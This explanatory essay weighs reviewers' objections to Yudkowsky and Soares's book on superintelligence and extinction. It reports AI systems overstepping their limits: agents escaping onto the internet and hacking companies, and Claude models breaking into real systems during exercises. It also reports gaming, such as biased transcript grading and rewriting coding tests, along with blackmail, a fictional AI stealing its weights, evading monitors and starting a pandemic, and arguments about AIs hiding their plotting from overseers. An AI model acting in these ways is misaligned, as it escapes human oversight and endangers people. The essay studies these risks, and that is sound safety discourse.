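# Reviewers' objections to near-certain doom in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

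## What does the book claim, and how did the newspapers receive it?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025, and it soon reached the New York Times best-seller lists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, it will kill everyone, and that governments must therefore stop its development worldwide. Many reviewers, including some who think AI is very dangerous, rejected the near-certainty of extinction, the call for a worldwide stop, or both.

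Both authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares, its president, previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to the publisher Penguin. MIRI works on alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. The institute had become more pessimistic well before the book. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was clearly not going to solve the alignment problem. The book, written for the general public, leaves more room for hope, but mainly through politics and hardly at all through engineering.

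### The thesis and its condition

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with an understanding of AI remotely like the present one, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The title omits the conditions about techniques and understanding, but *IABIED Book Review* quotes the full sentence.

So the thesis gives no date, and it allows that somebody might one day build a superintelligence safely. In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction they wrote independently of the book, MIRI's researchers also say they expect that better ways of building AI exist in principle, but they regard them as a long-term hope. A reader can also accept the conditional claim while doubting that anyone will build a superintelligence soon. The journalist Matthew Yglesias did roughly this in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz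 collected in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Yglesias doubts that superintelligence is imminent and agrees that releasing one at present levels of understanding would be profoundly dangerous, but he does not find zero odds of survival credible.

The authors believe the chance of survival is slightly above zero. Mowshowitz, a blogger who admires the book, puts their estimate at about 0.5 to 2 per cent, and would himself add "probably" to the title. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

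*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how someone can call a machine's goals unpredictable and still be sure of the outcome. Nobody knows which number will come up, but anyone holding a single ticket can be confident of losing. The comparison works only if training produces goals that humans could live with as rarely as a lottery ticket wins, which steps 3 and 4 below have to establish.

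### The argument in seven steps

1. Superintelligence is possible. No known law of physics stops machines at the human level, and machines escape limits that bind brains. MIRI's researchers point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the width of the birth canal restricted the growth of the human brain, whereas a company can often enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AI may also speed up AI research and so its own improvement, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion.

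2. Developers grow AIs and do not design them. A modern AI is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of numbers, the weights. No engineer chooses these numbers one by one. A procedure named gradient descent measures how well the network does on examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. The result can be very able, but its weights come with no explanation of what each is for. When a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", its developers had no faulty line of code to find and correct.

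3. Trained AIs acquire goals that nobody chose. "Goal" has a thin meaning here. For MIRI, an AI behaves in a goal-oriented way if it persistently changes the world so as to bring about a particular long-term outcome, with or without anything like human desire. The chess program Stockfish does this on the board, replanning whenever its opponent interferes. Training for long and difficult tasks favours such persistence. But it works on outward behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. *IABIED Book Review* gives an example from 2022, which the book does not use: researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a game level, and when they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and mostly missed it. An AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend is a misaligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares support this step mainly with an analogy to evolution,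 which shaped humans to reproduce but left them wanting other things.

4. Almost none of those goals leave room for humans. The authors expect the preferences of a mature AI to be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They imagine intelligent birds who care deeply that their nests hold a prime number of stones; human values would look about as arbitrary from outside. Hatred plays no part in the argument. Most goals are easier to reach with more matter and energy, and people use both. People might also switch the machine off or alter its goals, and either would get in the way.

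5. Humans would lose the conflict. Someone who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves (a person who could would play as well as Stockfish does) but can predict the result. For the same reason the authors decline to forecast how a superintelligence would win, and offer their story of an AI named Sable as one possible route among many.

6. There is only one try. Engineers normally learn by failing, and today's chatbots reached their present manners through long correction. The first AI able to seize control from humanity must be aligned at the first attempt, since nobody could undo the failure.

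7. Therefore the work must halt. The authors want a worldwide, enforced stop to work that could lead to superintelligence, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The book's argument makes doom nearly certain only if each of steps 3 to 6 is nearly certain. Suppose a superintelligence exists and each of these four steps has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. To reach 98 per cent overall, each step needs a chance of about 99.5 per cent. A reviewer can therefore find every step likely and still reject the title's claim, which is roughly the position of the friendlier critics. *IABIED Book Review* describes the difficulty of alignment as the point that informed critics dispute most.

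### The reviews

Stephen Marche panned the book in the New York Times on 27 August 2025, before it went on sale. He compared it to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being trapped in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. His more substantial complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to define terms such as "superintelligence" and "intelligence". The book does define them, on pages 4 and 20 respectively, as Steven Adler pointed out in a correction that Mowshowitz reprints. Adler added that readers could dispute the definitions, but that this would be a different criticism.

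In the Guardian on 22 September, the paper's non-fiction books editor, David Shariatmadari, was far warmer. Shariatmadari called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and recommended its arguments to anyone who cares about the future. The review's main reservation was about the track record of people who predict catastrophe, including Yudkowsky. This objection deserves more attention than Marche's complaint and is discussed at more length below.

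Reviews elsewhere were just as divided. On 13 September Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, wrote that he found the claims credible, hoped they were wrong and could see no way out. Jacob Aron had called the argument "fatally flawed" in New Scientist on 8 September, and thought the effort would be better spent on problems such as climate change. According to Mowshowitz, Aron supported the word "fatally" only by disputing whether an AI can want anything. If so, the objection fails, because step 3 requires only behaviour that keeps steering towards an outcome. Adam Becker made a stronger objection in The Atlantic, that the book offers no evidence-based scientific case. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the evidence for steps 4 to 6 must be indirect, and indirect evidence seldom justifies a probability of 99.5 per cent.

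Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, came closest to addressing the book's actual reasoning, in the Times Literary Supplement. Mowshowitz quotes the review at length in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agrees that nobody has solved alignment, that an AI might go rogue, that superintelligence might come relatively soon and that governments should worry more, but he rejects the claim that doom is inevitable. One of his reasons is that existing AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz fairly replies that the book's argument never assumed malice, because indifference is enough, as it is when humans destroy things that happen to be in their way.

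Marcus's other objection is stronger. He argues that a superintelligence might win a war against humanity, but that people would fight back after the first blow, so its victory is not assured. Mowshowitz is confident that this is wrong, and adds that it would hardly matter, since a large chance of defeat is reason enough not to build a superintelligence. That may be a good argument for a halt, but it doesn't support the title's claim that everyone dies, because a large chance of defeat is much less than certain death.

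### The objection from past predictions

Shariatmadari has reservations because many past forecasts of catastrophe did not come true, and because Yudkowsky once made a claim about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) that has aged badly. He does not treat this as a refutation, and concedes that a forecaster who has repeatedly been wrong may still be right.

The general part is that every past prophecy of the end of the world failed, so this one probably will too. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on the habit of dismissing people as "doomsday prophets", accepts that this induction is technically valid but calls it weak. One weakness is specific to extinction. Anyone alive to check prophecies of extinction will find that they all failed, however great the danger was. Forecasts of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because survivors can record the ones that came true as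 well as the ones that didn't.

Putting numbers on the induction reveals a second weakness. By Laplace's rule of succession, an old and crude method, the chance of a first success after *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). A hundred failed prophecies therefore leave the next one a chance of about 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 101. That is small, but not negligible when everyone's life is at stake. Raising it to 10 per cent takes evidence about 11 times more likely if the prophecy is true than if it is false, and raising it to 98 per cent takes evidence nearly 5,000 times more likely. The rule treats all the prophecies as alike, which they are not, since no body of scientists ever made a comparable case that railways would end the human race. Even so, the calculation shows that the induction is a much stronger objection to near-certainty that AI will kill everyone than to the belief that it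 might.

MIRI's researchers note that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most cited living AI scientists, all signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The alarm therefore does not depend on Yudkowsky's word. But Hinton has called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and on another occasion put the existential threat above 50 per cent, and neither figure is near 98 per cent.

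The personal criticism matters where readers have to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. Much of the argument does not require that trust. For instance, anyone can check with other researchers whether developers can read the weights of a neural network, and a bad forecast about nanotechnology has no bearing on the answer. The confidence in the later steps does require trust, because the 99.5 per cent figure comes from the authors' sense of how hard the problem is rather than from a calculation. Readers have reason to discount such a figure from a forecaster who has been too sure before, though it is hard to say by how much from a single example.

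Yudkowsky has answered the related charge of alarmism. He told Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" and that at some point somebody has to say what is happening. This explains the book's tone but does not address the forecasting record. A better defence is the distinction between hard calls and easy calls, which the book's online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, uses as its heading. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), it is difficult to imagine what AI will be able to do even a few years from now, but easy to predict that, by default, whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it. If that is right, a forecaster with a poor record on what technology will do and when can still be reliable about this outcome.

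But critics dispute whether the call is easy. A chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish because so many people have played it and lost, whereas no one has yet played a superintelligence. Events since publication support part of the book's case. The anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and by July 2026 were hacking other companies. This is good evidence for steps 2 and 3, that developers do not fully control what they grow. It is much weaker evidence for steps 5 and 6, since the agents were not superintelligent and people survived to investigate what had happened.

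## Would training by current methods give an AI fatal goals?

Developers do not fully control the AIs they grow, but that is far from enough to show that the AIs' goals would be incompatible with human survival. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on their analogy to evolution to support that conclusion.

### The evolution analogy

In the book, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, so humans will care about nothing else, eating only what nourishes them and having sex only to have children. The other correctly expects a jumble of drives that tended to go with reproduction, such as a liking for tasty food. People who understand natural selection still use contraception, and they sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which has no calories.

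*IABIED Book Review* adds that where several goals would produce the same behaviour, training may favour the simplest. A liking for sweetness is much simpler than a concern for one's number of descendants, and for most of human history it led to nearly the same behaviour. Then chemistry gave people sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI's goals to fit its training well enough until it has options that training never offered. They expect it to then pursue its own equivalent of sucralose.

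*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that sucralose is a flawed example because it arguably brings people closer to evolution's goal. Where sugar is plentiful, fewer calories can mean better health. Contraception is a clearer example. But even a clear example shows only that training can miss its target, not how often or how badly it does.

### How AI training differs from evolution

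Will MacAskill, a philosopher who takes the danger of takeover seriously, accepts the analogy with evolution as a warning that training does not automatically produce good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. AI developers, he argues, are trying to make models that will keep pursuing the intended goals in new environments, whereas evolution involved no such effort to make creatures that would keep maximising their offspring. Developers can observe a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, and can partly see inside it with interpretability tools. They can shape an individual mind throughout its training, while natural selection could only pick among genomes. They can also select against a desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

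Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, develop the point that training shapes a network more directly than evolution shapes a brain. A genome holds very little of the information in a brain, and none of what the animal learns during its life, so natural selection affects behaviour only indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think it resembles a child's learning more than it resembles evolution, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Their account of the mechanism seems right, but a child starts with a brain that evolution has already equipped to care what other people think, while a neural network starts with random numbers.

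Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had mistaken one premise for the whole argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution to support only the claim that the link between training and goals is complicated. The book then adds that some complications are hard to notice or repair, and that the worst appear late, after an AI has reflected on what it wants and corrected itself, or after it has built other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their conclusion depends heavily on this. If every complication were visible early and easy to solve, they write, they would be saying that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

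Gillen's account makes the argument more coherent, but also more dependent on premises with less support. He admits that the chapter doesn't support the claim that complications are hard to repair, and relies instead on the odd behaviour of chatbots described elsewhere in the book. Those cases show that today's repairs are incomplete. Nobody has much evidence about what happens when a very capable AI reflects on its goals. Reflection might move the goals far from anything human, or an AI that roughly cared about people might use it to correct its own errors. Testing can't easily settle this, because no developer can offer an AI a convincing chance to rule the world and then watch what it does.

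Max Harms, who works at MIRI, grants MacAskill far more. He agrees that the analogy has limited value and that developers could train an AI to behave fairly well in unfamiliar conditions, but he doubts that they will. At a minimum, he would want a clear and fairly simple goal, training in varied and hostile environments, tests in new, deliberately strange environments, and a restart from scratch whenever the AI failed. He predicts that the company that builds the first artificial general intelligence will not focus on this, and has suggested a bet on it.

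He may well win it, but this is a forecast about how companies will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim, that a mature AI's preferences will almost certainly be wrong "no matter how it was trained". Harms thinks a sufficiently paranoid training regime has a nonzero chance of producing a "semi-safe" AI even with current techniques, though that chance could be tiny. Even so, an argument that companies will be careless depends on conditions that a law or a bad accident could change, and it is hard to see how it could support a probability of 99.5 per cent.

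MacAskill objected to arguments about what "most" possible goals are like. He argued that most directions in which someone could fire a gun miss the target, but that this is no guide to how likely a person who is aiming is to hit it. Harms also concedes that the vast number of possible goals proves little unless the developers' aim is poor.

### Misaligned but not fatal

MacAskill argues that an AI could end up with goals nobody intended and still not try to disempower humanity. He distinguishes imperfect alignment, which he thinks current AIs have, from catastrophic misalignment, which would lead an AI to disempower humanity if it could. His example is a superintelligence that ultimately values only paperclips but is risk-averse, so it prefers a guaranteed quantity of resources to an even chance of twice as much or nothing. Such an AI might work for a salary instead of trying to take over.

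Suppose the AI's utility, the measure of how much it values an outcome, is the square root of the resources it receives. A guaranteed N has a utility of √N. An even chance of 2N or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × √(2N), or about 0.71√N. The AI therefore chooses the guaranteed N, although both options yield N on average.

That calculation assumes that people always pay. If the AI instead expects payment with probability q, and expects a takeover worth 2N to succeed with probability p, then cooperation is worth q√N and takeover is worth p√(2N). The AI therefore cooperates only if q is more than about 1.41 times p. The table gives a few cases, again only as an illustration.

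| Chance of payment | Chance that takeover succeeds | Value of cooperating (× √N) | Value of takeover (× √N) | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 | Cooperate |
| 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.71 | Cooperate |
| 60% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.71 | Take over |
| 90% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.99 | Take over |

Harms replies that trusting humans may be riskier for an AI than trying to take over, because humans might replace it or a rival AI might take over first. Even someone who thought life on Earth was already perfect would rather press a button that kept it that way than trust everyone else not to spoil it. As an AI becomes more powerful, its chance of taking over successfully rises, and beyond some point takeover becomes the more cautious choice.

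The square root is also too weak for realistic stakes, because a successful takeover would bring in far more than twice a salary. An AI with an even chance of seizing everything would demand a quarter of everything to cooperate, even if it were certain of payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which works out the proposal in detail, therefore recommends a utility function that levels off: u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets its degree of risk aversion. Utility never exceeds 1, and with α at 0.01, $394 already gives a utility of about 0.98. An AI that sees a 50 per cent chance of successful rebellion and a 51 per cent chance of payment will therefore cooperate for $394.

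Training need not hit the value of α exactly. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse would cooperate for about $3.94 million, which may still be cheap for superintelligent labour. But no sum is large enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay what they promised. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that an extremely powerful AI would probably think this. It suggests that earlier, weaker AIs could be paid to help align their successors. This depends on gradualism, the view that AI will improve in steps small enough for lessons from one generation to help with the next.

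Developers would also have to instil the risk aversion by training, which may fail here too if it instils goals as unreliably as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A wide target makes failure less likely but does not rule it out. Although MacAskill's example does not show that a superintelligence would be safe, it does show that a misaligned one need not be fatal.

Harms conceded that inference, though for a different reason. He had believed that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real opportunity to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. Then he considered corrigible AI, meaning AI disposed to let people correct it or switch it off. A nearly corrigible AI might decline to take over even when it could, and careful developers might then fix its remaining flaws. Harms wrote that he had been mistaken and that MacAskill's distinction was "a vital one". He still expects companies to be far too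 careless to reach that point, but the concession matters because the book's near-certainty requires imperfect alignment to be deadly in almost every case.

### Does a superintelligence need goals of its own?

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, questions an earlier step, the claim that a superintelligence must have long-term plans. She says the book barely argues for this, though she agrees that a superintelligence with such plans and no particular wish to keep people alive would wipe them out. Many people who are relaxed about AI imagine "a much better version of ChatGPT" that would help cure cancer by answering questions and have no goals beyond that. If companies could build such a system and stop there, most of the book's argument would not apply to it.

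Piper gives much of the answer herself. Companies are not trying to stop there; they want AI employees that act independently. Even answering a question typed into a browser can require an AI to plan research, carry it out and work around errors. This fits MIRI's point that training on long and difficult tasks favours persistence.

Persisting at a task is still different from having a goal that outlasts it. A builder can work doggedly until the house is finished and then go home. For persistence to lead to extinction, the AI must also carry some aim of its own from one job to the next and protect it against interference, and commercial pressure for useful agents does not obviously produce that.

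Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes much the same complaint, that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, but a note added to the review reports some evidence against it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked models to grade transcripts. They gave positive verdicts about 74 per cent of the time when told that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 per cent of the time when told that a positive verdict would lead to punishment. Grading on the merits would not produce such a gap, so the models appear to have put something else ahead of accurate grading. But sparing others from punishment is a kind motive, and the experiment does not show that it lasts beyond the task.

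### The evidence from existing AIs

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, argues that the book's theory fits real AIs badly. They learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, and when they misbehave, their motives are seldom alien. Chatbots flatter people because it keeps them using the chatbots. "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, flew into a jealous rage after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier adds that the available fixes work reasonably well. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, and overt hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

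Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate work with AI, go further. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of incident as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the "MechaHitler" episode. Barnett and colleagues reply that "human drives" would explain the list better, since humans blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was human. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that were morally similar to them.

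In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms maintains that AI minds are alien and very opaque, whatever the speed of progress. The supplement explains that friendly behaviour does little to change this view, because developers trained the chatbot repeatedly to behave that way and many different goals could make an AI act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could likewise be planning to poison everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people have long experience of co-workers and know why they usually bring cookies, whereas nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. But not knowing an AI's motives doesn't justify near-certainty that they are fatal.

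The essay's main objection is that the theory cannot be tested, because it predicts disaster from future AIs and nothing in particular from present ones. A defender can reply that if a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then optimists and pessimists should both expect good behaviour today, so that behaviour supports neither side. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a possibility, but it gives no reason to be confident in it. It also makes the list of six incidents harder to use as evidence. Misbehaviour that persists despite training against it is more informative than politeness instilled by training, but it shows only that control is imperfect.

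Collier also objects that Yudkowsky's conclusion never changes. In 2006 he assumed that engineers would design AI by hand, and he expected its values to become alien as it improved itself. Neural networks then replaced the technology he had imagined, and he now argues that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them. Collier finds it suspicious that such a complete change left the conclusion the same. Rob Bensinger of MIRI says the situation looks "a lot more dire" than it did in 2010, so MIRI has at least changed its view in one direction. A conclusion can also hold after one of its premises fails, if others support it. It is still unclear what would have made the authors less worried. Chatbots that understand instructions and mostly follow them seem an obvious candidate, and according to Barnett and colleagues neither author predicted them.

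Anthropic published better evidence in September 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. Investigators reran the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with added signs that the targets were real. The model largely continued, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

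Much of this supports MIRI. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote, which is close to the supplement's warning about friendly chatbots. Developers have the advantages MacAskill lists, yet Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning made the activity look permissible.

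The critics can point out that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and never tried to conceal what they had done. People also tend to believe what is convenient. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats these rates with caution, partly because a model that called this environment a simulation was correct.

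The improvement also bears on Bensinger's argument that developers' fixes hide symptoms without addressing their causes, so safeguards that work in English may fail when a user switches to Portuguese. Anthropic's failure to find a root cause for the biased reasoning is consistent with this argument. But biased reasoning had declined across successive models before the company was tracking it closely. Nobody was trying to fix it then, so a patch aimed at a known symptom can't explain the decline. Anthropic suspects that broader changes to training were responsible.

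The incidents also show that the theory is at least partly testable. Evidence that the models were secretly serving a purpose of their own would have strongly supported the book's account of AI goals, but Anthropic found no sign of such a purpose or of concealment. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI too weak to win has little reason to reveal such a purpose. That may be true, but then their confidence about a superintelligence's goals still rests mainly on theory.

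## Would gradual progress give humanity more than one try?

Experience might show what a superintelligence would want even if theory cannot. Developers could find and correct the faults in each generation of AI before building the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the first AI able to take over must already be aligned (step 6 of their argument, the one-try claim).

### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

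Collier argues that the one-try claim depends on a premise the book never defends. She says humanity would have a single try only if a discontinuity, meaning a sudden large jump in ability, made superintelligence so unlike existing AIs that nobody could learn how to align it by studying them. The book's introduction has two sentences on fast progress. AIs have so far improved along fairly predictable curves, and they have spent years in the range between a village idiot and Einstein, which Yudkowsky once expected them to cross in almost no time. Collier expects humanity to have more than one try if progress stays continuous, even at a brisk pace. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that his case does not depend on fast progress, but Collier disagrees.

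In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms replies that experience with weaker AIs does not count as a try at controlling one strong enough to take over. Suppose astronomers detect an asteroid so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers can use everything they know about spacecraft, but they still have only one chance. Similarly, an AI that tried to take over and failed would teach its makers something, but it would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms agrees that a long, slow period with weaker AIs would help, but he thinks the lessons could still fall short. He also notes that continuous progress can be fast, citing *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which existing trends lead to an intelligence explosion that kills everyone.

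Collier answered in the comments. She agreed that her wording about an intelligence explosion was inaccurate and withdrew it, saying she had chosen "the most extreme formulation". She still held that the book's argument needs some kind of radical discontinuity, because the book tries to show that present plans will fail, not just that they might. She would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. Harms then conceded that the book does not show that doom is certain. He wrote that it may be easy to predict what a vastly superior mind with the wrong goals would do to people, but it is hard to predict what alignment researchers will know by the time somebody builds one.

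By this point both accept that weaker AIs can teach researchers something useful, that the danger is unacceptable and that the book falls short of certainty. They still disagree about how likely methods developed on weaker AIs are to fail on the first AI able to take over, and about whether a misaligned superintelligence could take over at all. Harms's definition of a try can't settle either question, because the asteroid mission is also a first try and might well succeed.

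Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who called the book's theory unfalsifiable, goes further than Collier, arguing that there will be no single "it" to build. He expects AIs to take on more and more of the work of running the world, much as genetically enhanced humans might, with no one release that decides everything. Developers could fix each model after seeing it fail. One commenter replied that a gradual handover may still contain a point of no return, which people could pass without noticing. Much more of the stock market's value depends on investment in AI than it did five years earlier, and people in the same discussion were already using this as an argument against a ban.

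### Why the last step might differ from the others

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect failure that doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. They divide history into Before, when people can observe an AI's failures and learn from them, and After, when a failure kills the observers. Yudkowsky restated the point in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a critical essay by the alignment researcher Boaz Barak. He wrote that the lessons learned in Before must still apply in After, however smoothly AI moves from one to the other.

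The book's supplement explains the difficulty with a co-worker named Bob. Someone who wondered whether Bob would make a safe dictator could first appoint him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fake an opportunity for an AI to take power, but they would need a theory of how its mind works to know whether the fake was good enough, and that theory would be untested.

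Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that engineers often have to rely on machines in conditions they haven't tested. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that alignment will fail After, Yudkowsky has to say what makes After different, and the obvious answer is that an AI has been plotting and waiting. Shlegeris therefore compares the level of ability at which AIs start to plot with the level at which they could win. If they start plotting well before they could win, researchers can study plotting in AIs too weak to do much harm. If they start well after, people will for a while have AIs more capable than they are that aren't plotting, and can use them for alignment research. The danger is greatest if AIs reach both levels at about the same time, and he sees no strong argument that they will.

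Barak doubts that a plotting AI could keep its plans hidden. In his example, an AI called Bob would start as an intern, rise to manage teams of other Bobs and perhaps end up governing a province. Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects people to see many increasingly large failures. He thinks that if things end badly, it will be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all".

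One reply to Barak adds a further capability level, at which AIs can hide their plotting. Suppose AIs can reliably conceal plotting from level X upwards but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study only the clumsy plotters below X, and must trust that their methods will hold all the way to Y. Even very gradual progress from X to Y would teach them little about plotting, because they would see none. This is a better argument for the one-try claim than the book's analogies, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. It does require AIs that learn to hide long before they can take over, and that will wait for a later model to act. Barak finds the second condition especially unlikely. The argument describes how researchers could stop learning about plotting, but doesn't establish how likely that is.

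In an earlier exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with hypothetical numbers. He supposed that 24 things change between Before and After. Researchers notice 12 of them early and find another 6 by deliberately looking, but the last 6 take them by surprise. Everyone dies because a third of the researchers' solutions then fail, even though the other two thirds still work.

Whether everyone dies depends on how the safeguards combine. If there are five, each with a two-thirds chance of working, and they fail independently, the chance of safety is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, when all five must work. It is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or about 99.6 per cent, when any one is enough. Monitors that can each trigger a shutdown are closer to the second case. But an intelligent opponent would look for a weakness that the safeguards share, so their failures would not be independent. The true chance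 of safety could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, which makes 99.5 per cent confidence that the safeguards would fail hard to justify.

### Is there a jump in the story of Sable?

The book devotes three chapters to a story about Sable, an AI that its maker, Galvanic, sets to think overnight for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story, Sable's task is a large suite of mathematics problems, and it reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. During the night, Sable works out that it wants new skills and can gain them by changing its own weights. It also works out how to get around the restraints its makers trained into it. Its thoughts drift into concepts that Galvanic's monitoring tools cannot follow.

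Sable then steals a copy of its weights, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic that causes cancer. In Kraus's summary of the rest, Sable makes itself a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends out probes to conquer more of the universe.

Collier reads the night at Galvanic as a jump, because Sable gains an ability and a desire that no earlier AI had. Critics in the thread under Harms's reply see a difference of degree, because they think Sable, like earlier models, tries ways around an obstacle until one works. Claude models that rewrite coding tests to pass them already do this on a small scale.

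One critic corrected Collier, pointing out that Galvanic's engineers invented the reasoning in numbers and that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier accepted that she should have been more specific about the first point. But she cited a later passage in which Sable's thoughts spontaneously turn into a new language, and noted that Sable deliberately improves itself during training, which no earlier model in the book can do. The critic agreed that this capability was new and in some sense discontinuous.

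Collier is therefore right that the story contains a jump. The argument may not need it, though. Another commenter imagined an overseer with no sense of humour, whose job is to read an AI's thoughts. If the AI picks up sarcasm, its words stop meaning what they used to mean and the overseer does not notice, although the AI is hardly any cleverer than before. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a version with no breakthrough at all. AIs spread slowly through the economy, people patch their faults, and everything is mostly fine until, one ordinary Tuesday, the AIs together become able to cut humanity out if they try. The authors say they chose the version with Sable because it was plausible and easy to write. They even meant its middle part to be "especially slow and comprehensible", as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase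 go that way?*

The Tuesday version removes the jump but leaves Collier's best question unanswered. She asks why the lessons from Claude would be useless for containing Sable if Sable merely does more of what Claude does. A defender can say that many small changes could add up until the old methods fail. But if the methods failed little by little, researchers could usually watch them getting worse, unless the AI was hiding. The one-try claim therefore depends much more on concealment than on speed.

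### What would change before a superintelligence arrived

Shlegeris liked the first two parts of the book and recommends it to general readers. His main reservation, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the world may change in important ways before anyone builds a superintelligence. Shlegeris finds it plausible that everyone would die if somebody built one today with today's methods. But he argues that the book also assumes nothing will change enough beforehand to prevent this, and that it barely defends that assumption. Mowshowitz objects that Shlegeris does not name the changes he expects, though Shlegeris had named several elsewhere: years of experience with roughly human-level AIs, public alarm, and the chance to use those AIs for research and for guarding against stronger ones. Mowshowitz himself calls the time AI spends between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein "a major source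 of hope", but he expects it to last years, not decades.

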